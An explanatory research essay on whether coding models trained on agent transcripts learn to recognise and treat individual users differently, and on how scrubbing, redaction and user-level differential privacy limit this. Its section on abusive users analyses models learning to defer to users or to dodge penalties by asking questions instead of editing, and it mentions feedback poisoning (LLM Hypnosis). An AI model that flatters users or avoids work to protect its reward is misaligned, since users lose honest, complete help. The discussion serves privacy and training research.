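Jackson and colleagues report that their training signal is noisy and that progress requires large batches, so each update combines many sessions. Whether one person's preferences disappear in the average depends on whether the sessions contain a cue to that person's identity.

If Varga's sessions make up a share $f$ of a batch, the update is

$$g=f\,g_{\text{Varga}}+(1-f)\,g_{\text{others}}$$

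Each $g$ on the right is the average change to the weights from those sessions. When nothing distinguishes Varga from Lind, their sessions push the same behavior in opposite directions and partly cancel. But when `mvarga` appears in the text, her sessions can also change how the model responds to that name. Other people's sessions don't contain the name, so they should do little to reverse that change. In a large batch, her influence is very small but isn't canceled, and the small changes can add up over many batches.

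Much of this influence could still be lost. Because users share the same weights, updates from other sessions add noise and may overwrite what the model learned about her. Detecting a difference of a few percentage points in how often she approves of two kinds of reply would also take thousands of reactions, just as it takes thousands of test runs. A thousand sessions with 13 prompts each contain 13,000 prompts, but only a few of them would involve any particular choice, such as whether to contradict her. A model could plausibly learn a heavy user's strong preferences, but probably not her slight ones.

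Selecting examples by rating can also increase a minority's share of the training data. Williams and colleagues kept only the highest- and lowest-rated sixteenths of conversations. Suppose 2% of users were gameable, the selection covered all conversations together, and every conversation with a gameable user landed in the top sixteenth. Those users would then supply 32% of the approved examples. The same process could raise the share of one user in a million to at most 16 in a million.

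*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that users who could only submit prompts and rate the replies could make a model adopt false claims with a small amount of malicious feedback. But that feedback was designed to teach one falsehood, so it was much more consistent than an ordinary user's reactions, and it changed the model for everyone.

### Pushback and abuse

Some users insult or threaten their coding agents. How a later model trained on these sessions would treat those users depends partly on how the developer separates abuse from ordinary criticism, which is far more common.

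In the Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in another 45.7%. Baumann and colleagues counted even polite corrections as pushback, such as "Actually, let's do X instead", so Varga's "no. thats still local time" would count too. The figures are approximate because a language model labeled the messages, and it agreed with human labels on whether a message was pushback only 79% of the time.

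The rate of pushback also varies with the type of work, reaching 74% for user-interface work and for debugging version-control records. If Lind mostly builds interfaces, a model could learn to associate his name with complaints even if he is no harder to please than other users.

There is some evidence that users behave consistently across sessions. Baumann and colleagues assigned a user type to each session in SWE-chat, which has 589 users. One type was the "expert nitpicker", who makes precise corrections. On average, 74.5% of a user's sessions were of that user's most common type. However, 22% of users had only one session, so their rate was automatically 100%. If the average gives each user equal weight, the rate for the other users is about 67%. Expert nitpicker was also the most common type overall, so many sessions would match by chance.

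Abuse is much rarer. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) examined 777,453 English conversations from 2023, mostly from a website where people compare chatbots, and estimated that 0.90% of user messages mistreated the chatbot. That figure includes attempts to override the chatbot's rules and pressure for sexual content, so insults and threats were rarer still. People who test chatbots for fun may behave differently from programmers with a deadline.

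Insults and similar hostility became more common as conversations went on, from 0.53% of second messages to 1.25% of twelfth messages in conversations that lasted at least that long. This suggests that frustration causes some of it. The data contains no user identifiers, so it can't show whether the same people are hostile in every conversation. If most abuse comes from ordinary users having a bad day, a username would predict it poorly.

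### What rude prompts do within a session

Several recent experiments have tested how models respond to rude prompts. Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*, gave five open-weight models programming tasks with different introductions. One said that the user would be watching and warned of "very negative consequences" if the work wasn't good enough. On short programming problems, this threat led to fewer correct programs and more security warnings than a neutral request. Flattery and offers of credit also made the prompt longer but did not significantly reduce correctness, so the drop in correctness probably wasn't due to the threat's extra length.

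The same threat had no significant effect on correctness or security when the models fixed bugs in real software projects. Those tasks are closer to what a coding agent does, but their results varied much more between runs, so a small effect would be harder to detect.

*Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026) tested seven tones on 570 multiple-choice questions. The models had to answer with only a single letter. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the tones.

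| Model | Neutral | Threatening | Extreme flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 79.3 | 80.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4 | 71.2 | 78.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4 | 90.7 | 89.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9 | 64.2 | 60.5 |

Threats worsened the performance of three models and slightly improved that of the fourth. Flattery hurt Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's performance even more than threats did. In 2025, Dobariya and Kumar reported that GPT-4o did 4 percentage points better with very rude prompts than with very polite ones. In a repeat of that test on the same kind of small question set, the difference was only 0.4 points.

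Other studies of coding agents suggest that tone matters less than the information in the request. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) found that writing style had only small effects that varied by model, while stating the desired behavior raised success on bug fixes by 8 percentage points. It did not test rudeness. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) found that replacing a neutral simulated user with a nitpicking one lowered success from 29.3% to 25.3% for GPT 5.5 and to 22.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. The nitpicking sessions also had nearly twice as many turns, and nitpicking isn't the same as abuse. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026), Claude agents insulted one another while writing a program together but completed about as many milestones as usual.

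All of these effects occur within a session. They would affect a new user as much as a familiar one, and they should stop when the user starts a new session politely. An effect carried through training would appear in the agent's first reply to a polite request, only because the user's name was in the file path. None of these experiments tested for such an effect.

### What a model might learn about an abusive user

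Suppose a programmer named Ben Grant has insulted his agent in hundreds of sessions, and the developer uses his reactions as rewards to train the next model. Reinforcement learning would teach the model to retaliate against him only if retaliation earned a better score. What the model learns depends on what sets off the insults.

If Grant is equally abusive whatever the agent does, his reactions teach nothing on average. For a constant reward $c$, the expected update in a given context $h$ is

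$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[c\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h)\big]=c\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid h)=c\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so a penalty that applies equally to every action favors none of them. This holds only if the actions come from the model being trained. Cursor tries to ensure that by releasing new versions often. If a developer trains on old sessions and simply makes disliked replies less likely, Grant's constant complaints could push the model away from its normal behavior with him.

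More realistically, Grant becomes abusive when an edit fails. Suppose a risky edit works 60% of the time, a success adds 1 point and each complaint subtracts 1 point. A calm user complains once about a failure, so the edit is worth $0.6-0.4=0.2$ points on average. Grant sends three angry complaints, so with him the same edit is worth $0.6-0.4\times 3=-0.6$ points. If asking a question scores zero, the best policy is to make the edit for the calm user and ask Grant a question. If the developer counts only whether a user complained, regardless of how often or how rudely, the edit is worth 0.2 points with both users and the best policy is to make it for both.

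The main predictions about users like Grant make different assumptions:

| Prediction | What it assumes about training |
|---|---|
| More deference | Complaints lower the score, and he complains most when the agent disagrees with him |
| Defensive brevity | Failures cost more with him, while short answers, questions and unfinished work cost little |
| Poorer work | The model copies the agent's side of bad sessions, or his name comes to affect it as a threat would |
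| No effect | The model can't link the reactions to his name, or they teach it nothing specific to him |

Williams and colleagues found some evidence that models learn to defer to users: their chatbots learned to agree even with extreme political views when simulated users rewarded agreement. But bad code usually fails when someone runs it, so models are more likely to defer on matters of taste, such as how to organize a project, than on whether a function works.

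Training on users' reactions may not reward apologies either. Zeng and colleagues found that hostile language followed 3.16% of chatbot replies that contained an apology and 1.66% of those that didn't. Much of this difference probably arises because apologies and insults are both common in conversations that are going badly. But if apologies themselves annoy people, this training would discourage models from apologizing.

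Defensive brevity is the most plausible of the harmful changes because Composer has already learned to avoid penalties by asking questions instead of editing. But it learned this from all users together, and Cursor's fix would presumably also reduce the incentive to do it with Grant.

Poorer work is harder to explain through reward, because bad code produces more complaints. The model could learn it by imitation if the agent did worse in Grant's old sessions and the developer trained on them anyway. Grant's name might also come to affect the model as a threat does, because his name and threats often appeared together. But the name would probably have a weaker effect than an actual threat, and Deaconu and colleagues found no significant effect of threats on correctness or security when models fixed bugs in real projects.

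Training on transcripts would probably have no measurable effect on how an agent treats most abusive users. They have too few sessions, they are not abusive in all of them, and a developer can easily filter out hostile messages. A heavy user like Grant might get a slightly more cautious agent if the developer counted every angry message as negative feedback and left his username in the text. That caution might not last, because if the agent's extra questions annoyed him, he would complain about those too, and asking them would no longer lead to better feedback.

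## How well scrubbing would work

If a developer removed `mvarga` from every transcript before training, a model could not learn from those transcripts how to treat the person with that name. It could still learn from whatever the scrubbing missed or left in place. No published study appears to have compared how well models recognize users after training on raw and scrubbed agent transcripts. Researchers have measured how many names redaction tools miss and how often redacted text still identifies a person, but mostly in interviews, police reports and other ordinary prose.

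A model can recognize Varga only if a cue from its training data appears again in the new session. Scrubbing normally changes only the training data, because an agent needs real file paths to work on her computer. Varga can change which cues appear in a new session.

### Six methods applied to Varga's log

Four of the methods change the path on line 4 of the log:

```
original            /home/mvarga/projects/tidegauge/src/parse.lua
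deleted name        /home//projects/tidegauge/src/parse.lua
stable pseudonym    /home/user_4e1b/projects/tidegauge/src/parse.lua
fresh placeholder   /home/user_a/projects/tidegauge/src/parse.lua
shortened path      src/parse.lua
```

A stable pseudonym stays the same across all of one person's records, so all of Varga's sessions would contain `user_4e1b`. A fresh placeholder stays the same within a session but changes between sessions. A developer can also reformat the code or have a language model rewrite the prompts.

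| Method | What it removes | What can still link the sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting names | `mvarga`, her full name and her email address | `tidegauge`, Lua, her phrasing, her indentation |
| Stable pseudonym | The same strings | The same cues, plus the pseudonym itself |
| Fresh placeholders | The same strings | The same cues as after deletion |
| Shortening paths | `mvarga` and `tidegauge` in paths | Her full name and email address on line 3, Lua, her phrasing |
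| Reformatting code | The three-space indentation | Everything else, including her username |
| Rewriting prompts | "pls", "thats", doubled exclamation marks | Everything else, including the subject of her request |

Cutting every path at the project folder removes the project name, `tidegauge`, along with the username, and `tidegauge` appears nowhere else in the log. But it leaves the email address on line 3, which contains `mvarga`.

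The scrubber has to reformat the file and the agent's edits in the same way. If it changes the file's indentation to two spaces but leaves the agent's edits at three, the transcript shows an agent that ignored the layout of the file it had just read.

A rewritten first prompt might be "Please fix the time zone bug in the tide parser and run the tests without adding dependencies." This hides Varga's phrasing but still shows what she is working on, which is probably why Patel and colleagues could still identify the user behind 42.9% of paraphrased prompts.

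Scrubbing that shortens paths, deletes names, and reformats and rewrites the log would still leave evidence of a Lua program for tide data, a test tool, a time zone and a late hour. A new session would show `mvarga` and `tidegauge`, but the model would have learned nothing about either string from the transcripts. It could connect Varga to her old sessions only through Lua and tides, and it would treat anyone else who writes Lua programs about tides the same way.

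### Stable hashes in DataClaw

DataClaw is an open-source tool for publishing one's own coding-agent history on Hugging Face. It replaces the computer's username, and any other usernames the person lists, with stable hashes, which are strings computed from the names. It also removes email addresses and searches for passwords and keys. It applies these steps to tool calls and their results as well as to messages. It keeps the project name, the git branch and the time of each message. The documentation for version 0.3.2 also listed shortening paths to the project folder, but the documentation for version 0.4.1 doesn't.

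*An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) gives a typical formula for such a hash, which its researchers used to protect security logs:

$$t=\text{prefix}\,\|\,H(S\,\|\,v)$$

Here $v$ is the username, $S$ is a secret string called a salt, and $\|$ joins strings together. The function $H$ always gives the same output for the same input but is impractical to reverse. Without a secret salt, an analyst could compute the hash of `mvarga` and search for it. DataClaw's documentation doesn't mention a salt, but leaving it out would matter little for recognition, because a language model couldn't realistically compute the hash while reading a path.

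Suppose Varga publishes 600 sessions from `tidegauge` and 400 from a web shop, with her username replaced by `user_4e1b`, and a developer trains a model on them. Varga then uses the model in an empty folder at `/home/mvarga/projects/new`. The model may have learned a lot about `user_4e1b`, but nothing in the transcripts connects that string with `mvarga`, so it has no basis for treating her differently from a stranger.

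If she returns to `tidegauge` instead, the model could recall her tide sessions from the project name alone, because that name appears in both the training data and the new session. The hash could also link those sessions to her habits in the web shop, because `user_4e1b` appears in both sets of sessions. With fresh placeholders, the model would have to infer that link from weaker cues.

If she has renamed the project, only Lua, tides and her phrasing remain. Suppose these make it 30% likely that the session belongs to `user_4e1b`, who asks for tests with 90% of changes, compared with 20% for everyone else. The best prediction that the current user wants tests is then

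$$0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.2=0.41$$

or 41%, about halfway between treating her as a stranger and recognizing her with 60% certainty.

One missed name can undo much of this protection. For example, DataClaw doesn't anonymize images, so a screenshot of Varga's terminal could show `mvarga` in a session whose text contains `user_4e1b`. A model that processes images could learn that both names refer to the same person, which would link her real username to all 1,000 sessions. With fresh placeholders, the same screenshot would expose only one session.

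Using the same hash in live sessions would also restore the link. A company might replace usernames before text reaches its model and put the real ones back when the agent runs a command. If the company used `user_4e1b` for Varga every time, the model could recognize her by that pseudonym as easily as by her name. *BodhiPromptShield* (2026), a design for hiding personal data from agents during use, creates new placeholders for each session or task because reusing them can link repeated mentions of the same person.

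### What SWE-chat's redaction covers

Before releasing SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues ran Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool for finding personal data, over every user and assistant turn to remove names, email addresses and phone numbers. They also ran TruffleHog, which searches for credentials such as API keys and database passwords.

They describe no such step for tool calls or tool results. If the procedure covers only prompts and responses, it would leave Varga's log unchanged, because her two prompts contain no names and the agent writes no message to her. If "assistant turn" includes tool calls, Presidio would also have checked most of the paths, but it might not have recognized `mvarga` as a name. Under either reading, it would not have checked her full name and email address on line 3, because they are in a tool result.

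This is less careless than it sounds, because the sessions come from public repositories, where anyone can already see who made each change. But a developer who trains on the dataset shouldn't assume it contains no usernames.

Credential scanners don't solve this problem, since a username isn't a secret. *NovaFabric* (2026), a tool that records agent runs, uses a similar scanner and lists personal data in general among the things it misses. *CIDR* (2026), a dataset of companies' source code, used a more thorough procedure. It replaced author names and email addresses throughout each project's history, as well as names in comments and internal server addresses. It also removed project codenames, using lists supplied by the companies. A general tool would have no such list, so it couldn't detect that `tidegauge` identifies anybody.

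### How much redaction tools miss

In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested bc2, a redaction program they had built for California, on 1,067 police narratives. Prosecutors there must first read a case without names or mentions of race. A language model searched the redacted narratives for anything bc2 had missed, and the researchers used a sample of human labels to correct the model's errors.

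| Redaction | Narratives with at least one name left |
|---|---|
| None | 97.8% |
| Presidio | 71.3% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 66.6% |
| GABRIEL, an OpenAI tool, with GPT-5.4 | 22.8% |
| bc2, which uses GPT-4.1 | 2.1% |

The last figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because Walia and colleagues improved bc2 after studying its mistakes on the same narratives. Before those changes, bc2 left a name in 11.1% of the narratives. That is still half of GABRIEL's rate, even though bc2 uses an older model. Instructions written for the material may therefore matter more than the choice of model.

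A tool can catch nearly every mention of a name and still fail on most documents. If each narrative mentioned names 20 times and a tool caught each mention with a 94% chance, it would leave at least one name in 71% of narratives, which is about Presidio's result. A coding session can repeat a username far more often. If a tool catches each mention with probability $r$ and a name appears $m$ times, then

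$$\text{expected misses}=m(1-r),\qquad P(\text{no misses})=r^m$$

If a username appears 200 times, a scrubbing tool with 99% recall will miss two mentions on average and has about a 13% chance of removing all of them. To have a 99% chance of removing them all, it would have to miss no more than about one mention in 20,000.

This calculation assumes that misses are independent, and in code they often aren't. A rule that replaces whatever follows `/home/` will catch every username in that position but miss every username that `ls -l` lists as a file's owner, because no path comes before it. So one user's name may never leak while another's leaks hundreds of times, depending on which commands their agents run.

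The results of other tests vary widely with the type of information. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that Presidio found 97% of the scanned documents that contained a US Social Security number, Google's tool 93%, Amazon's 77% and Microsoft Azure's 70%. But all four tools missed the same seven of the eleven types of sensitive information that the researchers had marked. On *REDACT* (2026), a test with 51 types of personal information in 25 languages, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.636 out of 1. The score combines the share of personal details that a tool finds with the share of its findings that are correct.

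Usernames in file paths should be much easier to remove than names in prose. A developer can read the username from the first path, or from the account before de-linking it, and then replace that exact string throughout the session. DataClaw does much the same with the computer's own username. The main difficulty is usernames that are also ordinary words, such as `test` or `will`, because replacing them everywhere would damage commands and code. At least for usernames as distinctive as `mvarga`, a developer's failure to filter names would therefore be a larger problem than the limits of current technology.

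### Who can still identify redacted text

Even if scrubbing removes every name, the surrounding facts remain. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested whether models could identify people from such facts, using 822 invented interviews about using AI at work. Each interview was based on public information about a real person who had answered questions on a Reddit forum. Models tried to name the person, usually with web searches.

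To test redaction, Wen and Li used 143 interviews that at least one of twelve model setups had solved. The table shows how often, on average, the setups named the right person.

| Change to the interview | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Presidio | 62.0% |
| Presidio and paraphrasing | 45.9% |
| Removing phrases that a trained model marked as identifying | 35.1% |
| Replacing true details with plausible false ones | 34.2% |

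At least one setup still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews scrubbed with Presidio alone. Presidio changed only 0.42% of the characters, because the combination of an unusual job, a project and a date contains few names to remove. Using false details worked better, but some models attributed the contradictions to transcription errors and still named the right person.

Web search makes this test harder to apply to a trained coding model. The closest comparison is GPT-4.1 Mini without search, which had to rely on its weights. It identified the person in 16 interviews (11.2%) before redaction, 8 (5.6%) after Presidio and 7 (4.9%) after Presidio and paraphrasing. These counts are small, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Three stronger models named 15% to 28% of all 822 people without search, but Wen and Li didn't test these no-search versions on redacted interviews.

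The people in this experiment also had public web pages about themselves, which most coding-agent users may not have. Wen and Li found verified matches for only 43 (3.4%) of 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had redacted and released. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) counted 53 in the same collection. The rate was much higher for interviews that mentioned something searchable. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) identified the people behind 6 of 24 interviews in which scientists had mentioned a publication. A session about a public code repository is searchable in the same way, since the code can lead to its maintainer.

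The police study shows that indirect cues can also help a model guess which group a person belongs to. Walia and colleagues estimated how well a model could rank cases within a county by whether the arrested person was non-white, with random ranking scoring 50%. The model scored 82% with the full report, 70% without the names, race and skin color that California requires prosecutors to hide, and 63% when the researchers also removed locations, hair color and eye color. Scrubbing a transcript could similarly hide that the user is Varga but still leave clues to her country, experience or profession.

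### Disguising a programmer's style

Formatters change only the layout of code, so disguising a programmer's deeper habits requires rewriting the code itself. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry*, Pordanesh and Tan (2026) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to disguise ten samples of Java code. They tried four approaches, including imitating a famous programmer and translating the code into C++ and back, and gave each instruction both in one prompt and in several steps. This produced 160 rewritten programs.

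A classifier matched code to its project with 95% accuracy. Rewriting the code with GPT-3.5 fooled the classifier 24% of the time, and rewriting it with GPT-4 fooled it 29% of the time. Translating the code into C++ and back worked best, fooling it 35% of the time.

Pordanesh and Tan then put 80 of the rewritten programs back into their original projects. Of these, 46 compiled and passed the project's tests, 33 didn't compile, and one compiled but failed a test. Many of the failures occurred because the model had renamed something the rest of the project used. Only eight programs both passed the tests and fooled the classifier.

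These numbers are weak evidence about current models, which would break far less code. The sample also has only ten programs, one of which accounts for almost a third of the successful disguises. Because the classifier identified projects rather than people, some of what the models failed to hide may have been the project's vocabulary.

For transcripts, rewriting the code may not be worth the effort. In many sessions the agent writes nearly all of it, so rewriting would mostly hide the agent's style. It would also leave the subject unchanged, and Desai and colleagues' rewriting tests suggest that the subject alone can be enough for a model to identify a writer it has learned to recognize well.

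### What scrubbing breaks

Deleting the username turns a working path into `/home//projects/tidegauge`, which doesn't exist on Varga's computer. If the scrubber writes `[NAME]` instead, the transcript shows the agent reading `/home/[NAME]/projects/tidegauge` successfully. A model trained on enough such transcripts might write `[NAME]` in a live command, which would then fail.

Shortened paths can cause a similar problem. Some agents' tools require a file's full path, so a model that has learned to write `src/parse.lua` may have to retry. The safest substitute for a real username is an ordinary-looking one that stays the same within a session but changes between sessions. Paths then look normal, and the agent's commands still match their results.

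The developer could also leave `mvarga` in place and set the training mask to 0 on those characters. The model would not learn to write the name, but it could still learn what follows it, because the name would remain in the context.

General-purpose tools also remove things that aren't personal. In *PerceptFence* (2026), which tested redaction on screens that a technical-support assistant might see, one rule mistook `deploy@10.0.4.12` for an email address. In all 45 cases, it removed the server address an engineer would need to fix the connection. Presidio removed file names in the same test. In the tutoring transcripts from *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), more than 99% of the items labeled as driver's license numbers were ordinary numbers, yet Presidio missed 159 names. Code is full of line numbers, version numbers and error codes that could cause the same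 mistakes.

Stronger redaction doesn't always help much. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) found that 35.5% of protected information still leaked in messages between AI agents after redaction with Presidio, and 28.3% after blanket redaction. Blanket redaction also removed about 80% of the information the agents were allowed to share.

Even scrubbing that makes no mistakes removes some information the developer could use. A model that plays users in tests needs to see prompts such as "no. thats still local time", and polite paraphrases would teach it to play someone easier to work with. Removing each user's identity may lose less. Huang and colleagues found that instructions drawn from many developers' sessions helped an agent at least as much as instructions drawn from the user's own, so a user's habits may remain mostly as useful without their name.

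### Limiting each user's influence

User-level differential privacy doesn't require finding the identifying text. It limits how much all of one person's data can change the trained model. The standard definition, which Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, use, compares two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ only in whether they contain one user's records:

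$$\Pr[\mathcal A(D)\in\mathcal S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal A(D')\in\mathcal S]+\delta$$

Here $\mathcal A$ is the randomized training procedure, and $\mathcal S$ is any set of possible trained models. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a very small allowance for exceptions. The inequality must hold for every user and in both directions.

For example, let $\mathcal S$ be the set of models that would start most of `mvarga`'s new projects in Lua. Suppose training without Varga's sessions has a 1% chance of producing such a model. The middle column shows how high adding her sessions could raise that chance. The last column is for an observer who starts out 50% sure that the developer trained on her sessions. Both columns ignore $\delta$.

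| $\varepsilon$ | Highest chance of a Lua default | Most certain the observer can become |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 88% |
| 8 | 100% | 99.97% |

These are worst-case limits, and a real model may reveal much less. But at $\varepsilon=8$ the formula alone rules out almost nothing in this example.

#### How training enforces the limit

In the main method that Chua and colleagues tested, each training step picks $n$ users at random, samples some of their records and computes

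$$\tilde g=\frac1n\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{g_i}{\max(1,\lVert g_i\rVert/C)}+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\right)$$

The gradient $g_i$ is the average change to the weights computed from user $i$'s sampled records. The division clips any change larger than $C$ down to $C$, so Varga has no more influence on a step with a thousand sessions than with ten. The last term adds enough random noise to hide one user's contribution. In Kandpal and colleagues' tests, clipping without noise didn't protect users, but they clipped per text or per batch rather than per user.

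Developers can also convert a limit on single texts into a limit for each user. In the simplest conversion, a limit of $\varepsilon$ per text becomes $k\varepsilon$ for a user with $k$ texts, and $\delta$ grows too. Google's technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained from scratch with $\varepsilon\le2$ for every sequence of 1,024 tokens. For a user with ten such sequences, the limit becomes 20, which allows a probability to rise by a factor of about 485 million. One long coding session could fill more than ten sequences.

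Sinha and McKenna (2025) acknowledge this limit in *VaultGemma*, their announcement of the model. The model essentially doesn't learn a fact that appears in only one sequence, but it can generally learn one that appears in many, as a link between `mvarga` and Lua would. They recommend user-level protection where the data clearly belongs to particular users, as agent transcripts do.

#### What it costs

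VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it answered 11.2% of questions correctly, compared with 39.8% for Google's similar-sized Gemma 3. On an easy science test, it scored 51.8% and Gemma 3 scored 71.3%. However, Google found memorized training text in all its ordinary Gemma models but none in VaultGemma.

Adding differential privacy only during fine-tuning reduces accuracy less, but the loss can still be large. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 79.5% to 48.3% at $\varepsilon=8$ and 46.2% at $\varepsilon=3$. Random guessing among MNLI's three answers would score about 33%. On a task that sorts news articles by subject, accuracy fell from 90.1%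 to between 75% and 77%. *DP-SelFT* (2026), which proposes a better method, also describes the loss from private fine-tuning as often substantial.

Chua and colleagues measured how much protecting whole users worsens a model's predictions. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the Enron emails and treated each sender as a user. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. With up to ten emails per sender, perplexity was 19.5 without privacy protection, 28.5 at $\varepsilon=8$ and 35.2 at $\varepsilon=1$. The increase at $\varepsilon=8$ equals about half a bit of extra loss per token. On book summaries, where each book counted as a user, perplexity rose only from 25.6 to 27.0 at $\varepsilon=8$.

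Ganesh and Charles (2025), in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, got more encouraging results with a 350-million-parameter model on news articles and posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow. The privately fine-tuned models did better than the same model without fine-tuning, so the private data was still worth using. They also found that privacy required much less noise than earlier calculations had suggested.

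It isn't clear how these drawbacks would change for a commercial coding model. A large provider could include many more users in each step, which would reduce the noise because the formula for $\tilde g$ divides it by $n$. But Ganesh and Charles note that the noise becomes a bigger problem as models grow, and commercial models are far larger than any of these. No AI company appears to have announced a leading coding model trained with user-level differential privacy.

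#### Why the developer needs user labels

To cap a user's contribution, a developer must know which sessions belong to that user. Ganesh and Charles found that the median number of texts per user was a good cap for one of their two methods. If the median were 12 sessions, Varga would contribute 12 of her thousand, and the model would have much less opportunity to learn about her. Such a cap is useful even without added noise, since limiting each user's texts was the most effective measure that Kandpal and colleagues tried.

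De-linking, which Anthropic applies to its users' sessions, can prevent a developer from limiting how much each user influences the model. If the developer removes the user ID and keeps no substitute, Varga's thousand sessions look like sessions from a thousand different people. Each session would get its own allowance, so together they could have a thousand times the influence allowed for one person.

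De-linking and caps can still work together. The developer could give each account a random number and store it beside the text, where the model never reads it. The training program would use the number to group sessions by account, and the developer could delete it afterward. The number would help protect Varga as long as it stayed out of her file paths, where it would help a model recognize her.

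Even then, the guarantee covers only the data grouped under her account. If she had a second account, it would count as a second user. Her colleagues' sessions may contain her name and email address in the project's history. Private fine-tuning also wouldn't remove a link the model had already learned from her public code.

### What users can do

The most direct precaution is to turn off training in the account settings, though this usually affects only future use. A user who does this should also be careful with feedback buttons, because Anthropic lists material submitted through its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons as a source of training data separate from the chats people choose to share.

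People who want to share their sessions can run the agent in a container with a generic username such as `dev` and put the project in a folder such as `/workspace`. The project's files might still contain the name `tidegauge`, and git would still print Varga's name and email address. She could set a generic name and address in git for future commits, but earlier commits would keep her real ones.

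A container also helps when a model has already learned to associate a username with something. If a model has linked `mvarga` with Lua, the username can't trigger that association in a new session where it never appears. Varga's project and phrasing could still identify her, though these are harder for a model to connect with a private person.

Anyone who publishes transcripts should read some of them first. DataClaw asks for the user's full name so that it can search for it in the export, and requires a manual check before uploading anything. That check is a good time to look for project names, clients and colleagues, which the automatic rules are likely to miss.

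Hiding Varga's username could remove a convenient default, but she can replace it by writing "use Lua for new projects" in an instruction file.
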